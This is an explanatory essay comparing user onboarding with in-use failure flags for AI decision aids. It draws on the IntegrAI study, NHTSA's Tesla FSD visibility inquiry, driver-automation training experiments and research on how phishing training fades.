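# Telling users where an AI fails: onboarding before use compared with flags during use

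## What each method asks of the user

In AI-assisted decision making, a person decides with advice from an AI system and is free to ignore that advice. Examples include a doctor reading a scan alongside a computer's suggested diagnosis and someone checking their junk folder before emptying it. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver in poor visibility whose car points out traffic lights. The driver has to make one decision from the view through the windscreen and the car's suggestion.

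People can always ignore an AI's advice, so in theory they should do at least as well with it as without it, but it is hard to know when to ignore it. Developers can teach users before first use where the AI fails, or show an alert whenever a case comes up that the AI tends to get wrong.

Both methods depend on the AI's errors clustering in failure regions, which are describable sets of cases where the AI errs much more often than usual or does worse than the person using it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, give the example of an email filter that wrongly marks marketing emails as spam 53% of the time. "Marketing emails" is a useful description because a user can tell at a glance whether a message is one.

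An AI can be weak in a subject and still be more accurate than the user. Suppose an AI answers 95% of general questions correctly but only 75% of questions about law. A user who would get half of the law questions right alone should still take its answers. Mozannar and colleagues therefore compare the error of the AI's decision with the error of the person's own decision in each case. The best choice is to use the AI only where the person's error is larger. On this test, a failure region depends on the user, so law would be a failure region for an expert in law but not for a novice.

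Cabrera and colleagues explain that developers often cannot repair an AI's faults, because fixing one fault in a neural network may cause new failures elsewhere, and the extra training data is expensive and sometimes hard to find. They present descriptions of AI behaviour as an interim measure that lets people work with an imperfect system while its developers try to improve it.

### Mental models and the two ways of relying badly

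A mental model is a user's working beliefs about how an AI behaves and when it errs. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) represents it as a function, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which is T if the user trusts the AI to get input *x* right and F if not. Real mental models are less complete, because users build them from limited experience.

Users' expectations also draw on what they already know. Google's *Mental models*, a chapter of guidance for product designers, describes someone who hears "automatic photo tagging" and expects the software to tag photos as a person would. The app finds many pictures of a friend but misses some that show her from the back. Most people would have recognised her, so the user did not expect the failure.

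Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or leaving automation on in situations it can't handle. In the notation above, the user's model has a T where the AI fails. A manager over-relies on an AI-written summary if they approve a budget from it without noticing that it omits a major cost. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, or switching automation off in situations it could handle. Someone under-relies on a spam filter that handles most mail well if they sort every message by hand after losing one invitation to it.

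Reliance, unlike trust, is something people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. They also note that a user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without judging any of it. That user will also accept the system's errors when a case falls in a failure region. What they call appropriate reliance requires the user to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

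### A driving system in fog

For a car that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, fog is a failure region if the car's cameras cannot detect the vehicle ahead in it.

Onboarding is teaching given before first use about what an AI does well and badly. Here, the carmaker would explain before the first trip that the system cannot cope with fog and that the driver should take over when fog comes down. After that, the driver is on her own. (Google uses the word more broadly, for a process that begins with advertising and continues for as long as someone uses the product.)

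A failure flag is an alert shown with a single case when it matches a known failure region. If the carmaker uses flags, it might teach drivers nothing in advance. Software in the car checks the conditions throughout the trip, and when they match the description of fog, the driver sees a request to take over.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a case similar to this example. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a camera-only driver assistance system. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which is in effect a failure flag. NHTSA has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that software may have fallen short. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD either did not detect common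 conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, also suggests that the drivers may not have realised that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked Tesla to list every way it communicates the system's limits in poor visibility, both before and during operation. It also asked about public statements, including a post in which Elon Musk said that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had said that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Such statements shape drivers' mental models too, so onboarding has to compete with them. The inquiry was still open in August 2026, when the agency gave Tesla more time for part of its reply (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*,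 2026).

### Remember, recognise, act

Onboarding prevents an error only if the user completes three steps. A driver, for example, must remember that the AI has trouble in fog, recognise that the present conditions count as fog, and take over.

The steps come from research on computer security, where people have long had to apply training to threats that appear without warning. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* sets out the stages between a security message and the behaviour it is meant to produce. She calls remembering "knowledge retention" and recognising "knowledge transfer".

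How well a person remembers the training depends partly on their long-term memory, how often the message comes up and how interactive the training was. A driver may not encounter fog until months after the first trip, and may have forgotten the lesson by then.

Recognising when a warning applies can be difficult, even for a user who remembers it. A driver may know the rule about fog but not apply it to a thin haze at dawn. Fog varies in density, and the density that impairs the cameras may differ from the density that impairs human vision. NHTSA accounts for this in its questions to Tesla by requesting performance figures for fog along with the visibility range or fog density at which they hold. In Cranor's example, a person who has learned to spot fraudulent emails may cope with messages that resemble the training examples but miss the same trick when it arrives through another channel.

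Acting requires the user to be willing and able to do better than the AI would have. A driver who takes the wheel in fog usually can. But a birdwatcher who learns that an app confuses two species of sparrow knows to doubt its answer, yet may not know which one they are looking at. Cabrera and colleagues therefore say that a description of AI behaviour should be actionable, meaning that it should help people decide whether and how to override the AI.

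A flag can spare users from having to remember where the AI fails and recognise those situations themselves, but they still have to act. Cranor similarly says that users may not need knowledge transfer for security warnings that appear automatically when software detects a hazard, because they do not have to work out when the warning applies. How much users must remember depends on the flag. A driver who is shown a full sentence ("Fog ahead, take over now") needs to remember very little, but one who is shown an amber icon she last saw in the manual has to recall what it means.

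Acting on a flag also takes several steps. The driver has to notice the message, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it and know what to do next. Cranor places messages on a scale from passive, such as an icon that changes colour, to active, such as a screen that blocks the user's task until the user responds. A flag's position on that scale affects whether anyone sees it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers' ability to respond.

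### What a failure flag is not

Three other devices are easy to confuse with failure flags. The table shows how each might appear in the foggy-car example.

| Device | What the driver gets | What the driver still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Failure flag | A message when the car enters fog | How to respond |
| Permanent notice | "This system can make mistakes" at every start | Whether this is one of the bad moments |
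| Confidence score | A percentage that changes throughout the trip | How low is too low |
| Withheld answer | Automation that switches itself off | How to drive the car unaided |

A permanent notice is the same on good cases and bad ones, so it cannot help a user tell them apart. The published guidance does not clearly separate such notices from failure flags. Microsoft's *Pattern 2D*, a design recommendation headed "Provide low performance alerts", advises designers to identify the contexts in which performance drops and, if possible, to detect them in real time, which describes a failure flag. But it also covers products at an early stage of development, and Microsoft (2021) gives the example of a label in Teams showing that a feature is in "Preview". Such a label applies to the whole feature, whatever the user is doing with it.

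A confidence score varies from case to case, but it usually reports the AI's own estimate that its answer is correct, and an AI may be confidently wrong throughout a failure region. The user must also choose a cut-off for the score, whereas a flag comes with that choice already made and can draw on a separate record of where the AI has failed. In Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light task, the AI's confidence appears with each prediction, while advice on whether to use the AI appears in a separate dashboard. A developer could also build a flag from a score by showing an alert whenever the score falls below some value.

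When an AI withholds an answer, the user does not have to decide whether to rely on it. Google advises designers to provide an ordinary, non-AI way to finish the task when the system is uncertain. A related technique, "learning to defer", uses a second model to decide whether the person or the AI should handle each case. With a flag, the AI's output stays on the screen and the user can still accept it. The difference matters in a moving car. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the poor conditions that FSD detects while staying on, those it detects before handing control to the driver, and those it cannot detect at all. An alert in the first situation is a flag, and the handover in the second is a withheld answer. In the third, the driver has only her own judgement and whatever she remembers from onboarding.

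### What decides the comparison

Published design guidance recommends both early explanation and help during use. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* advises product teams to create realistic mental models, for example with first-run screens and disclaimers, and to signal when users should verify an output. Microsoft's *Use guidelines for human-AI interaction* likewise begins with setting expectations, then covers timely, relevant help and handling errors. Google recommends that products be open about their limits at first use, but adds that people learn better from short, explicit information at the moment they need it. This advice is sensible, but it gives developers little help in deciding how much to invest in each method. Microsoft also warns that many measures against over-reliance can backfire.

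Onboarding prevents an AI error in a known failure region only if the user remembers the condition, recognises that the case meets it, and acts correctly. Even if each step has a 0.8 chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance of completing all three is only about 0.51, so nearly half of the errors get through.

With flags, the probability that the user catches an AI error is *s* × *c* + (1 − *s*) × *q*. Here *s* is the flag's sensitivity, the share of cases in the failure region that it marks; *c* is the chance that the user responds correctly to a flag; and *q* is the chance that the user catches an error that the flag misses. The formula leaves out false alarms, or flags on cases where the AI is right, which take up the user's time and may affect *c*.

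Both onboarding and flags may become less effective over time. People forget, so the value of *r* may be high on the day of the onboarding lesson and much lower by the first winter fog. A driver who responds to the first flag may not respond to the fiftieth, a decline that researchers call alert fatigue.

Adding flags to onboarding may make users less likely to catch problems themselves when no flag appears. A driver who has come to expect a message in fog, for example, may treat a blank screen as a sign that the car can handle the conditions. The developer then has to weigh the errors that flags prevent against the ones that drivers would otherwise have caught. If flags had no such effect, adding them would prevent more errors whenever users were likelier to respond correctly to a flag than to catch the problem themselves.

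## How onboarding teaches where an AI fails

A developer has to find a failure region and describe it in words before teaching it to users. Experts can write such guidance by hand, but there is no standard way to do it. In 2023 Mozannar and colleagues published IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds regions in data, describes them in English and supplies the material for a short course. They tested it on spotting traffic lights in blurred photos of roads and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The AI systems they used, an object detector and GPT-3.5, are now old, and newer ones may fail in different places. A developer can run the same procedure on another model if there are enough records of people working with it.

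### Finding regions where habits should change

IntegrAI begins with a record of how people use the AI before anyone has taught them where it fails. For every case, the record contains the correct answer, the AI's answer, the answer a person gave alone, and whether people chose to use the AI. In the traffic-light task, 25 participants judged photos on their own and then with the AI's help, and pressing a "Use AI" button counted as relying on it. The cases must not come from the AI's training data, because that would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

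A second model then converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar cases close together. For photos, Mozannar and colleagues used CLIP, which places images and text on the same map, so a photo of an empty road at night should be close to the phrase "an empty road at night."

A region is a stretched ball on this map. A case belongs to it if

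‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*

Here *e* is the embedding of the case and *a* is the AI's advice, joined into one list of numbers. The centre of the region, *c*, is a list of the same size. The symbol ∘ multiplies each number in the difference by the matching number in *w*, a list of weights. The double bars stand for the length of the result, and *γ* is the region's radius. A large weight makes the region narrow in one direction, while a weight near zero makes it wide. Because the position includes the AI's advice, a region can cover only the night photos in which the AI reports no traffic light.

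Many balls would fit on the map, so the algorithm needs a way to choose between them. It uses the gain, which measures how much better people would do in the region if they followed a new rule there:

*G* = Σ [*l*(*y*, *H*₀) − *l*(*y*, *H*₁)]

Σ adds up the result for every case in the region. The correct answer is *y*. *H*₀ is the final answer if people keep their present habit of using or ignoring the AI, and *H*₁ is the final answer if they follow the region's rule. The loss, *l*, measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so *G* is the number of errors the rule removes.

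Suppose a region contains 100 night photos. Users ignore the AI there and get 30 wrong, while the AI gets 12 wrong, so the rule "use the AI here" has a gain of 18. If users already relied on the AI for these photos, the gain would be zero and a lesson would waste their time. IntegrAI therefore leaves out weaknesses that users already allow for and includes regions where the AI is good but users distrust it.

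The algorithm adds regions one at a time. In each round it fits one candidate region with the rule "use the AI" and another with the rule "ignore the AI", then keeps the one with the larger gain if that gain passes a minimum. The next round measures gains against people's habits as corrected by the regions kept so far. Where regions overlap, people follow the rule that most of those regions share, and outside all regions they keep their existing habits.

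Each region must also be neither too small nor too large, and most of its cases should call for the same choice. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues set that share at 80%, which allows a rule to be wrong for a fifth of the cases it covers, and a user who learns the rule perfectly will still make those errors.

It is less certain that the regions match weaknesses a person would recognise. To check, Mozannar and colleagues simulated people and AIs with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an AI that is good with daytime photos and bad with highways. They compared the regions that IntegrAI found with the ones they had built in. On one measure of agreement, where random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1, IntegrAI scored 0.02 for road photos, 0.07 for everyday photos and 0.17 for exam questions. Competing methods also scored close to 0.

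Regions can still be useful when they differ from the ones a person would name. With the real traffic-light detector, following ten of IntegrAI's rules exactly gave an error rate of 17.8% on new photos, compared with about 19% for rules from three other methods. But people can follow a rule exactly only if they can tell which cases it covers, and that depends on how the region is described.

### Describing a region by contrast

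A driver can't use the formula for a region shaped like a stretched ball, so IntegrAI has a language model describe the region in words. The model receives a short text, such as a photo's caption, for each of 15 random examples from inside the region and five from outside, and describes what sets the first group apart.

The algorithm then tests the description by placing it on the same map as the cases. It finds which case outside the region is most similar to the description and which case inside is least similar. It gives both to the language model as counterexamples, and the model writes a new description. This can repeat for several rounds.

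Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a region made up of photos of night-time highways with no cars. The first description mentioned highways at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather but left out the absence of cars, because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The algorithm then found a photo that resembled the description but was outside the region, showing a city street on a clear night with many cars. It also found a photo inside the region, showing a highway on a clear night. After two rounds, the description referred to a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

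Much of the description's quality comes from the outside examples. In a separate test, the language model had to find one word for a set of photos that all contained an apple. It answered "fruit" when given only inside examples, and "apple" when given outside examples and five rounds of correction. Across the whole test, including outside examples improved every measure of quality, while further rounds helped only slightly. In onboarding, a description that is too broad would lead users to distrust the AI in cases it handles well.

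### The lessons

Before the lessons, users try a few cases alone and read what Mozannar and colleagues call a human-AI card. The card lists the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data and what it was trained to do. It also gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, with figures for some types of case.

The traffic-light card listed average accuracy as 78% for the AI and 72% for people. The AI was right on 90% of photos with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. Users could do little with that comparison because their task was to decide whether a blurred photo contained any traffic light, so they could not know which group it belonged to until they had answered. The card also had a figure of 75% for daytime or overcast photos, which users could recognize for themselves.

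Each lesson then covers one region. The user does a practice case from the region and can see and use the AI's answer. The case is picked at random from those that fit the region's rule, so it is never an exception. Next, the user finds out whether they were right and whether the AI was right. After this feedback, the lesson explains that the case belongs to a larger group. It gives a description of the group, the advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of people and of the AI, and a gallery of other examples.

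After the last lesson, users repeat the ones they got wrong. The design draws on research suggesting that people often decide by recalling similar past cases. The gallery therefore matters as much as the rule, because it gives users more cases to compare with a new one. In user trials, the course improved accuracy on traffic lights but not on exam questions.

### When users wrote their own rules

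IntegrAI supplies the rules because an earlier method had left users to work them out. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had people either answer questions about short Wikipedia passages themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The questions covered 11 topics, and the AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

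The 50 people who took the course worked through nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They also saw two more examples, one similar enough for the same lesson to apply and one just different enough for it not to, and a list of typical words that hinted at the topic. Each person then wrote down a rule, for example, that the AI was bad at chemistry and flowers but not at geography.

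Only 25 of the 50 drew the right lessons. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that were about the type of question instead of its topic. One of them wrote that the AI was good at "people", when the real group was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote rules that the researchers could not understand. A comparison group saw examples with the most influential words highlighted but without the contrasting pairs, and only 14 of 50 got the rules right. Contrast helped these learners, as it later helped IntegrAI's language model, but half of those who had it still got the rules wrong, even though the problem was much tidier than most real ones.

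The people with accurate rules also did better afterwards. On a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, they scored about 63, compared with 54 for those with inaccurate rules. The rules may not have caused the difference, since people who pay more attention may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, almost the same as the 57.6 of an untaught group. But the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before choosing whether to use it, while the taught group had to rely on what they had learned.

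Teaching helped people choose when to answer for themselves. The taught group scored 67.6 on the questions they answered themselves, compared with 57.6 for the untaught group. Teaching did not help people choose when to hand a question to the AI, and even those with accurate rules often failed to follow them. They didn't need to remember their rules, which stayed on screen throughout the test, but they still had trouble recognising when a rule applied or acting on it.

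### What drivers know and what they do

Research on driving separates knowledge from behaviour more clearly, because researchers can give drivers a written test and then put them in a simulator. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two such experiments, run for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. Each had 60 participants and covered three systems: adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front; lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back into its lane; and a highway system that combines speed control with continuous steering.

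In the first experiment, everyone watched a video about how the systems work and where they fail, such as in bad weather or where lane markings have faded. One group watched only this video, and another also learned about the driver's role. A third group got feedback on a knowledge test they had taken before the video, with the correct answers and an explanation of their mistakes.

Knowledge rose in all three groups. The average score on adaptive cruise control rose from 70% to 82% with the basic video and from 62% to 91% with feedback. Some of that larger gain may come from the test itself, because the feedback group had already gone through the post-training questions with the right answers.

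The participants then drove through short scenarios in a simulator and were told to switch a system off when it reached its limits. Here the training groups hardly differed, making the right decision 68% to 72% of the time, and the extra feedback had no clear benefit.

The type of situation mattered much more, as the share of correct decisions shows:

| Situation | Correct response | Drivers who gave it |
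|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | Switch off cruise control | 98% |
| Lower speed limit | Slow down | 92% |
| Faded lane lines | Switch off lane keeping | 48% |
| Dark tunnel | Switch off cruise control | 43% |
| Moderate highway curve | Leave the highway system on | 58% |

Drivers did best where an ordinary driver would slow down anyway. In the dark tunnel, fewer than half switched off the cruise control, and those who did took about 17 seconds on average to do so after the tunnel came into view. Many intervened on the curve, though the highway system could handle it. The same drivers were therefore prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance soon after training.

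Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about training. It had no untrained group, so the results compare one kind of training with another and cannot show whether all three improved decisions. Zhang and colleagues also programmed the systems to keep working even in conditions they are not designed for. A driver whose car copes with five dark tunnels can come to believe that tunnels are safe, whatever the training video said. A few participants said afterwards that they had left a system on because nothing seemed wrong with it, and the researchers note that real drivers may do the same.

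The second experiment compared videos with training in a real car, and demonstrations with practice. Training in the car produced larger gains in knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues again found no evidence that any type of training led to clearly better decisions about switching off. Inconclusive evidence suggested that training in the car helped most in situations like those in the training, while videos helped in a wider range of situations. If this pattern is real, it is an example of the problem with knowledge transfer that Cranor describes in security training.

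An older experiment, published in 2019 as *Should I take over?*, did include people with no training. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car driving through a city. Half had received specific information, like that in an owner's manual, about what the system could and couldn't do. Participants pressed a button whenever they thought the car could no longer handle the situation. The information did not appear to help them decide, but with only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers concluded that manuals may not be enough and that drivers may need support in the car, suited to the situation.

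These driving studies show that training reliably raises test scores, but its effect on decisions is unproven. The drivers in the AAA Foundation's simulator had been trained shortly beforehand, so forgetting probably does not explain most of their mistakes. A driver can know that lane keeping works poorly with faded lines without knowing how faded the lines can be before it becomes unreliable.

### Teaching how often an AI fails

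Some onboarding only gives users an idea of how reliable the AI is, for example by letting them see it at work, without describing where it fails. In her thesis on facial recognition and predicting whether offenders will reoffend, *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, Estévez Almenzar (2025) found that brief exposure to a system's performance helped people match their trust to its quality and reduced over-reliance on poor systems. This is useful when a whole system is bad. But if a system is good except in one failure region, a few successful examples from outside that region could give users the wrong impression.

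A warning is quicker still. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings in an imaginary medical task. Participants judged whether tissue samples showed a disease by checking whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 and wrong on all ten samples with one mix of colours, so it had a clear failure region. The warning appeared once, before participants started working with the AI, so it was a form of onboarding, although it did not name the failure region.

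In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples in the failure region. People who read nothing about accuracy made errors on 29%. People who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information, made errors on 20%, which was not clearly different from either of the other groups. The benefit of the "20% wrong" message became clear only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when uninformed participants had begun to follow the AI more. The warning did not make people worse at samples where the AI was right.

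The warning in the second experiment was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. It also helped. Warned participants had an error rate of about 17%, compared with about 30% for the others. But when Vicente and Matute repeated this test in their third experiment, the rates were 32% and 35%, a difference too small to count as an effect. People who did the same task without any AI made errors on only 4% of these samples.

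Participants in the third experiment knew in general that the AI could fail. Among those who worked with it unwarned, 81% said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 19%, close to the true 17%. Following it still led them to make errors they would probably have avoided alone. A rule naming the failure region might have worked better in this task, where anyone could see the mix of colours, but the experiments did not test one.

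The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the AI was switched off, participants who had used it without a warning kept making its characteristic error more often than people who had never used it. Participants who had read the warning showed no clear difference from people who had never used the AI.

### Who takes the training

All these experiments measure how training affects people who receive it, but outside experiments many people do not. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction on these systems and learn mainly by trial and error. In one survey it reviews, fewer than half of the owners of cars with partial automation had consulted the manual about the automation. In another study, more than three quarters of participants had received some instruction from a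 dealer, but fewer than 17% described it as formal.

A car dealer also has only one chance, at the sale, to teach one person. Used cars are often sold without a dealer, and families share cars. Greatbatch and colleagues cite a finding that the driver was not the registered owner in about two in five vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

According to AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn’t Make Perfect* (2022), car owners may understand driver assistance better after six months of use, but they still had gaps in their understanding compared with drivers who had been given a short, intensive hands-on session. A small group of owners also became overconfident. Rare failures are especially hard to learn about from experience, because a driver may go months without meeting one.

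Even a good onboarding course is less useful when many users skip it. If a course prevents half of the errors made by people who take it, but only half of users take it, it prevents about a quarter of errors overall.

Greatbatch and colleagues therefore tested what kind of training drivers would choose to use. They asked people to drive a new electric car along a 107-mile route and left training materials in the car without telling the drivers to use any. Everyone had a simple flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points on the road. Drivers were more likely to report using the interactive messages than the video or the flip-book. More than 80% of those offered the messages completed most or all of them.

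This is encouraging, but the drivers knew they were in a study, and Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether the messages made them safer. The team also chose a route with light traffic and set the messages to begin on straight stretches of road, which would be harder to arrange for every driver. Although the messages played during the drive, they were not failure flags, because the team timed them based on where it was safe to teach rather than whether the system was about to fail.

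Experts the team consulted suggested locking some features until the driver had finished training. They also recognized that this would be difficult in a shared car, which would need a way to identify the driver.

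## What users forget after onboarding

A driver may learn in July that her car can't handle fog and not meet any fog until November. Experiments on AI onboarding provide little evidence about such a gap, because Mozannar and colleagues tested people in the same session as the lessons, and Vicente and Matute gave their warning just before the task. Better evidence about what happens over weeks and months comes from drivers who use adaptive cruise control (ACC) and from office workers who learn to spot phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or file.

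### Forgetting the rule or ceasing to expect it

A driver who learned during onboarding not to use her car's automation in fog may still leave it on in fog later. She may have forgotten the rule, or she may remember it but no longer expect a failure because nothing has gone wrong so far. If she has forgotten, she needs to hear the rule again, but a driver who has stopped expecting failures needs a reason to take it seriously.

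People forget rules they rarely use, and they rarely use a rule about a rare condition. In the earlier example, where each of the three steps had a 0.8 chance of success, halving the driver's chance of remembering the rule also halves her chance of preventing the error, from about 0.51 to 0.26.

A driver can stop expecting failures through perfectly sound reasoning. Suppose a system fails on one in ten trips through fog. After onboarding, the driver thinks there is an 80% chance that this warning is true and a 20% chance that the system always copes. If the warning is true, the chance of 20 foggy trips in a row without a failure is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.122. After 20 such trips, Bayes' rule puts her belief in the warning at

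0.8 × 0.122 / (0.8 × 0.122 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33

The warning is still true, but she now has good reason to doubt it. She should probably take over in fog anyway, because a crash is far worse than a few miles of steering. If she learned in onboarding only that the system "fails in fog", she may have expected it to fail every time, and one uneventful trip could be enough to make her stop believing the warning.

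### Drivers who read about failures they never met

Beggiato and Krems published an experiment on this problem in 2013. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes that experiment and a later study on real roads.

The experiment tested 51 drivers in a simulator, in three matched groups of 17. Each group read a different description of the same ACC system. One was correct, an idealised one left out the problems that drivers would meet, and the third warned of extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

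The three groups began with different mental models, but with use their models converged on that of the correctly informed group. Drivers who had read the idealised description learned about the problems by running into them, while problems that drivers had read about but that never occurred tended to disappear from their mental models.

Beggiato also measured whether drivers expected problems, by giving them a visual task to work on throughout each drive. A driver who expects a problem should spend less time on the task and more time watching the road. Correctly informed drivers did spend less time on the task when a difficult situation arose. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Drivers who had read about problems that never occurred had already become less cautious by the second drive.

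The over-warned drivers were correcting a false belief, not losing useful knowledge. But a driver can't tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare failure, because both are followed by many uneventful trips.

The road study is more relevant to onboarding because it used a real car with real limitations. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance rose quickly at first and levelled off after the fifth drive, at about 185 km or 3.5 hours of driving. Limitations that the drivers never experienced again tended to disappear from their mental models.

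The study had only 15 drivers on one route, so it can't give a reliable rate of loss. It also had no group that read the manual and then didn't drive the car, so it can't separate forgetting from discounting. In the simulator, drivers relaxed after a single drive, which suggests that discounting plays a part.

In the simulator, over-warned drivers began with less trust in the system, but their trust grew steadily, as did the trust of correctly informed drivers. Trust fell throughout the experiment among drivers whose description omitted the problems. Beggiato concluded that developers should describe limitations fully and then remind users of them from time to time.

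### Six months with a new car

The AAA release on new vehicle technology, mentioned in the previous section, summarised a study of people who had recently bought their first car with ACC. The full report, by Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, shows how the owners' knowledge changed. The owners took the same test six times over about six months. It had eight questions about what ACC does and 15 about its limitations, and on the true/false questions they also rated their confidence in each answer. The averages for the 37 owners who completed the study were:

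| Week | Functions correct | Limitations correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

From the start, the owners knew what ACC does. Their knowledge of its limitations rose by about eight points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and nearly all of the rise came in the first two months. Their confidence rose by 13.5 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it kept rising after their knowledge had levelled off.

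By the end, 12 of the 37 owners had fairly weak knowledge but high confidence, averaging 67% on the test and 90% on confidence. Since the start, their confidence had risen by 18.5 points while their scores had fallen by 3.6. The fall in scores may mean little, because Carney and colleagues grouped the owners by their final results, which makes a fall among the low scorers more likely to appear. The gap between confidence and knowledge is more worrying, because a driver who feels sure of a system has little reason to reopen the manual.

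At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in a simulator where ACC failed to respond to three hazards. Carney and colleagues compared them with drivers from an earlier experiment who had received either extensive training or almost none. When the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a slow motorcycle, the owners reacted more slowly than the well-trained drivers. The two groups did not clearly differ when the hazard was roadworks or a car that drifted towards the hard shoulder.

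The owners had not all taken the same course at the start, so the study measures what people learn from use, not how long they remember a lesson. Still, these owners learned little about limitations in six months of driving, so everyday use is unlikely to replace a refresher.

### How quickly phishing training fades

Phishing training resembles onboarding in that people learn to recognise a rare kind of case and must apply the lesson months later without a prompt. Researchers have measured how its effects fade more carefully than they have for onboarding. *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) followed a German state surveying office after its staff took a compulsory tutorial of three to four hours on phishing, passwords and general security.

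To test the staff, the researchers showed them screenshots of ten phishing emails and ten genuine ones and asked which were which. They scored the answers with a measure called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of phishing emails a person identifies, *F* is the share of genuine emails the person wrongly calls phishing, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who guesses scores 0. Someone who catches 80% of phishing emails and wrongly suspects 20% of genuine ones scores about 1.7. The measure is useful because a person can't raise it by calling everything phishing.

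| Time of test | People | Average *d*′ | Share of the initial gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | |
| Just after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months, no reminder | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

Reinheimer and colleagues concluded that the tutorial's effect had worn off after six months, because from then on scores were no longer statistically significantly better than before the tutorial. In the follow-up *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues still found a significant improvement after five months.

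The figures fit a quick loss of about half the gain, followed by a much slower decline or none at all. They don't show that the lesson stops working after five months, because each row describes a different, fairly small group of people, and the group tested after a year did better than those tested after six or eight months. If AI onboarding fades in the same way, a test on the day of the course will greatly overstate what users know for most of the following year.

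### Tests that people do not see coming

The German employees knew that some of the emails were phishing, but people at work are usually thinking about something else. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues measured behaviour during ordinary work, using eight months of simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. Employees failed a test if they clicked on the link.

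Every employee had to complete online security training once a year, but due dates were spread throughout the year, so Ho and colleagues could compare people who had just finished the training with people who had finished it many months before. They adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures.

Each additional 30 days since the training multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000). After a year, the odds were about 2% lower, a difference too small to matter, whereas forgetting would have raised them. Employees who had completed the training within the past month failed about as often as those overdue to repeat it.

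The more likely explanation is that the annual training had little effect on behaviour in the first place, so there was little to fade. The lesson could also have lasted, but the German results make that hard to believe. The study had no group of employees who had never taken the training, so it can't show which explanation is right.

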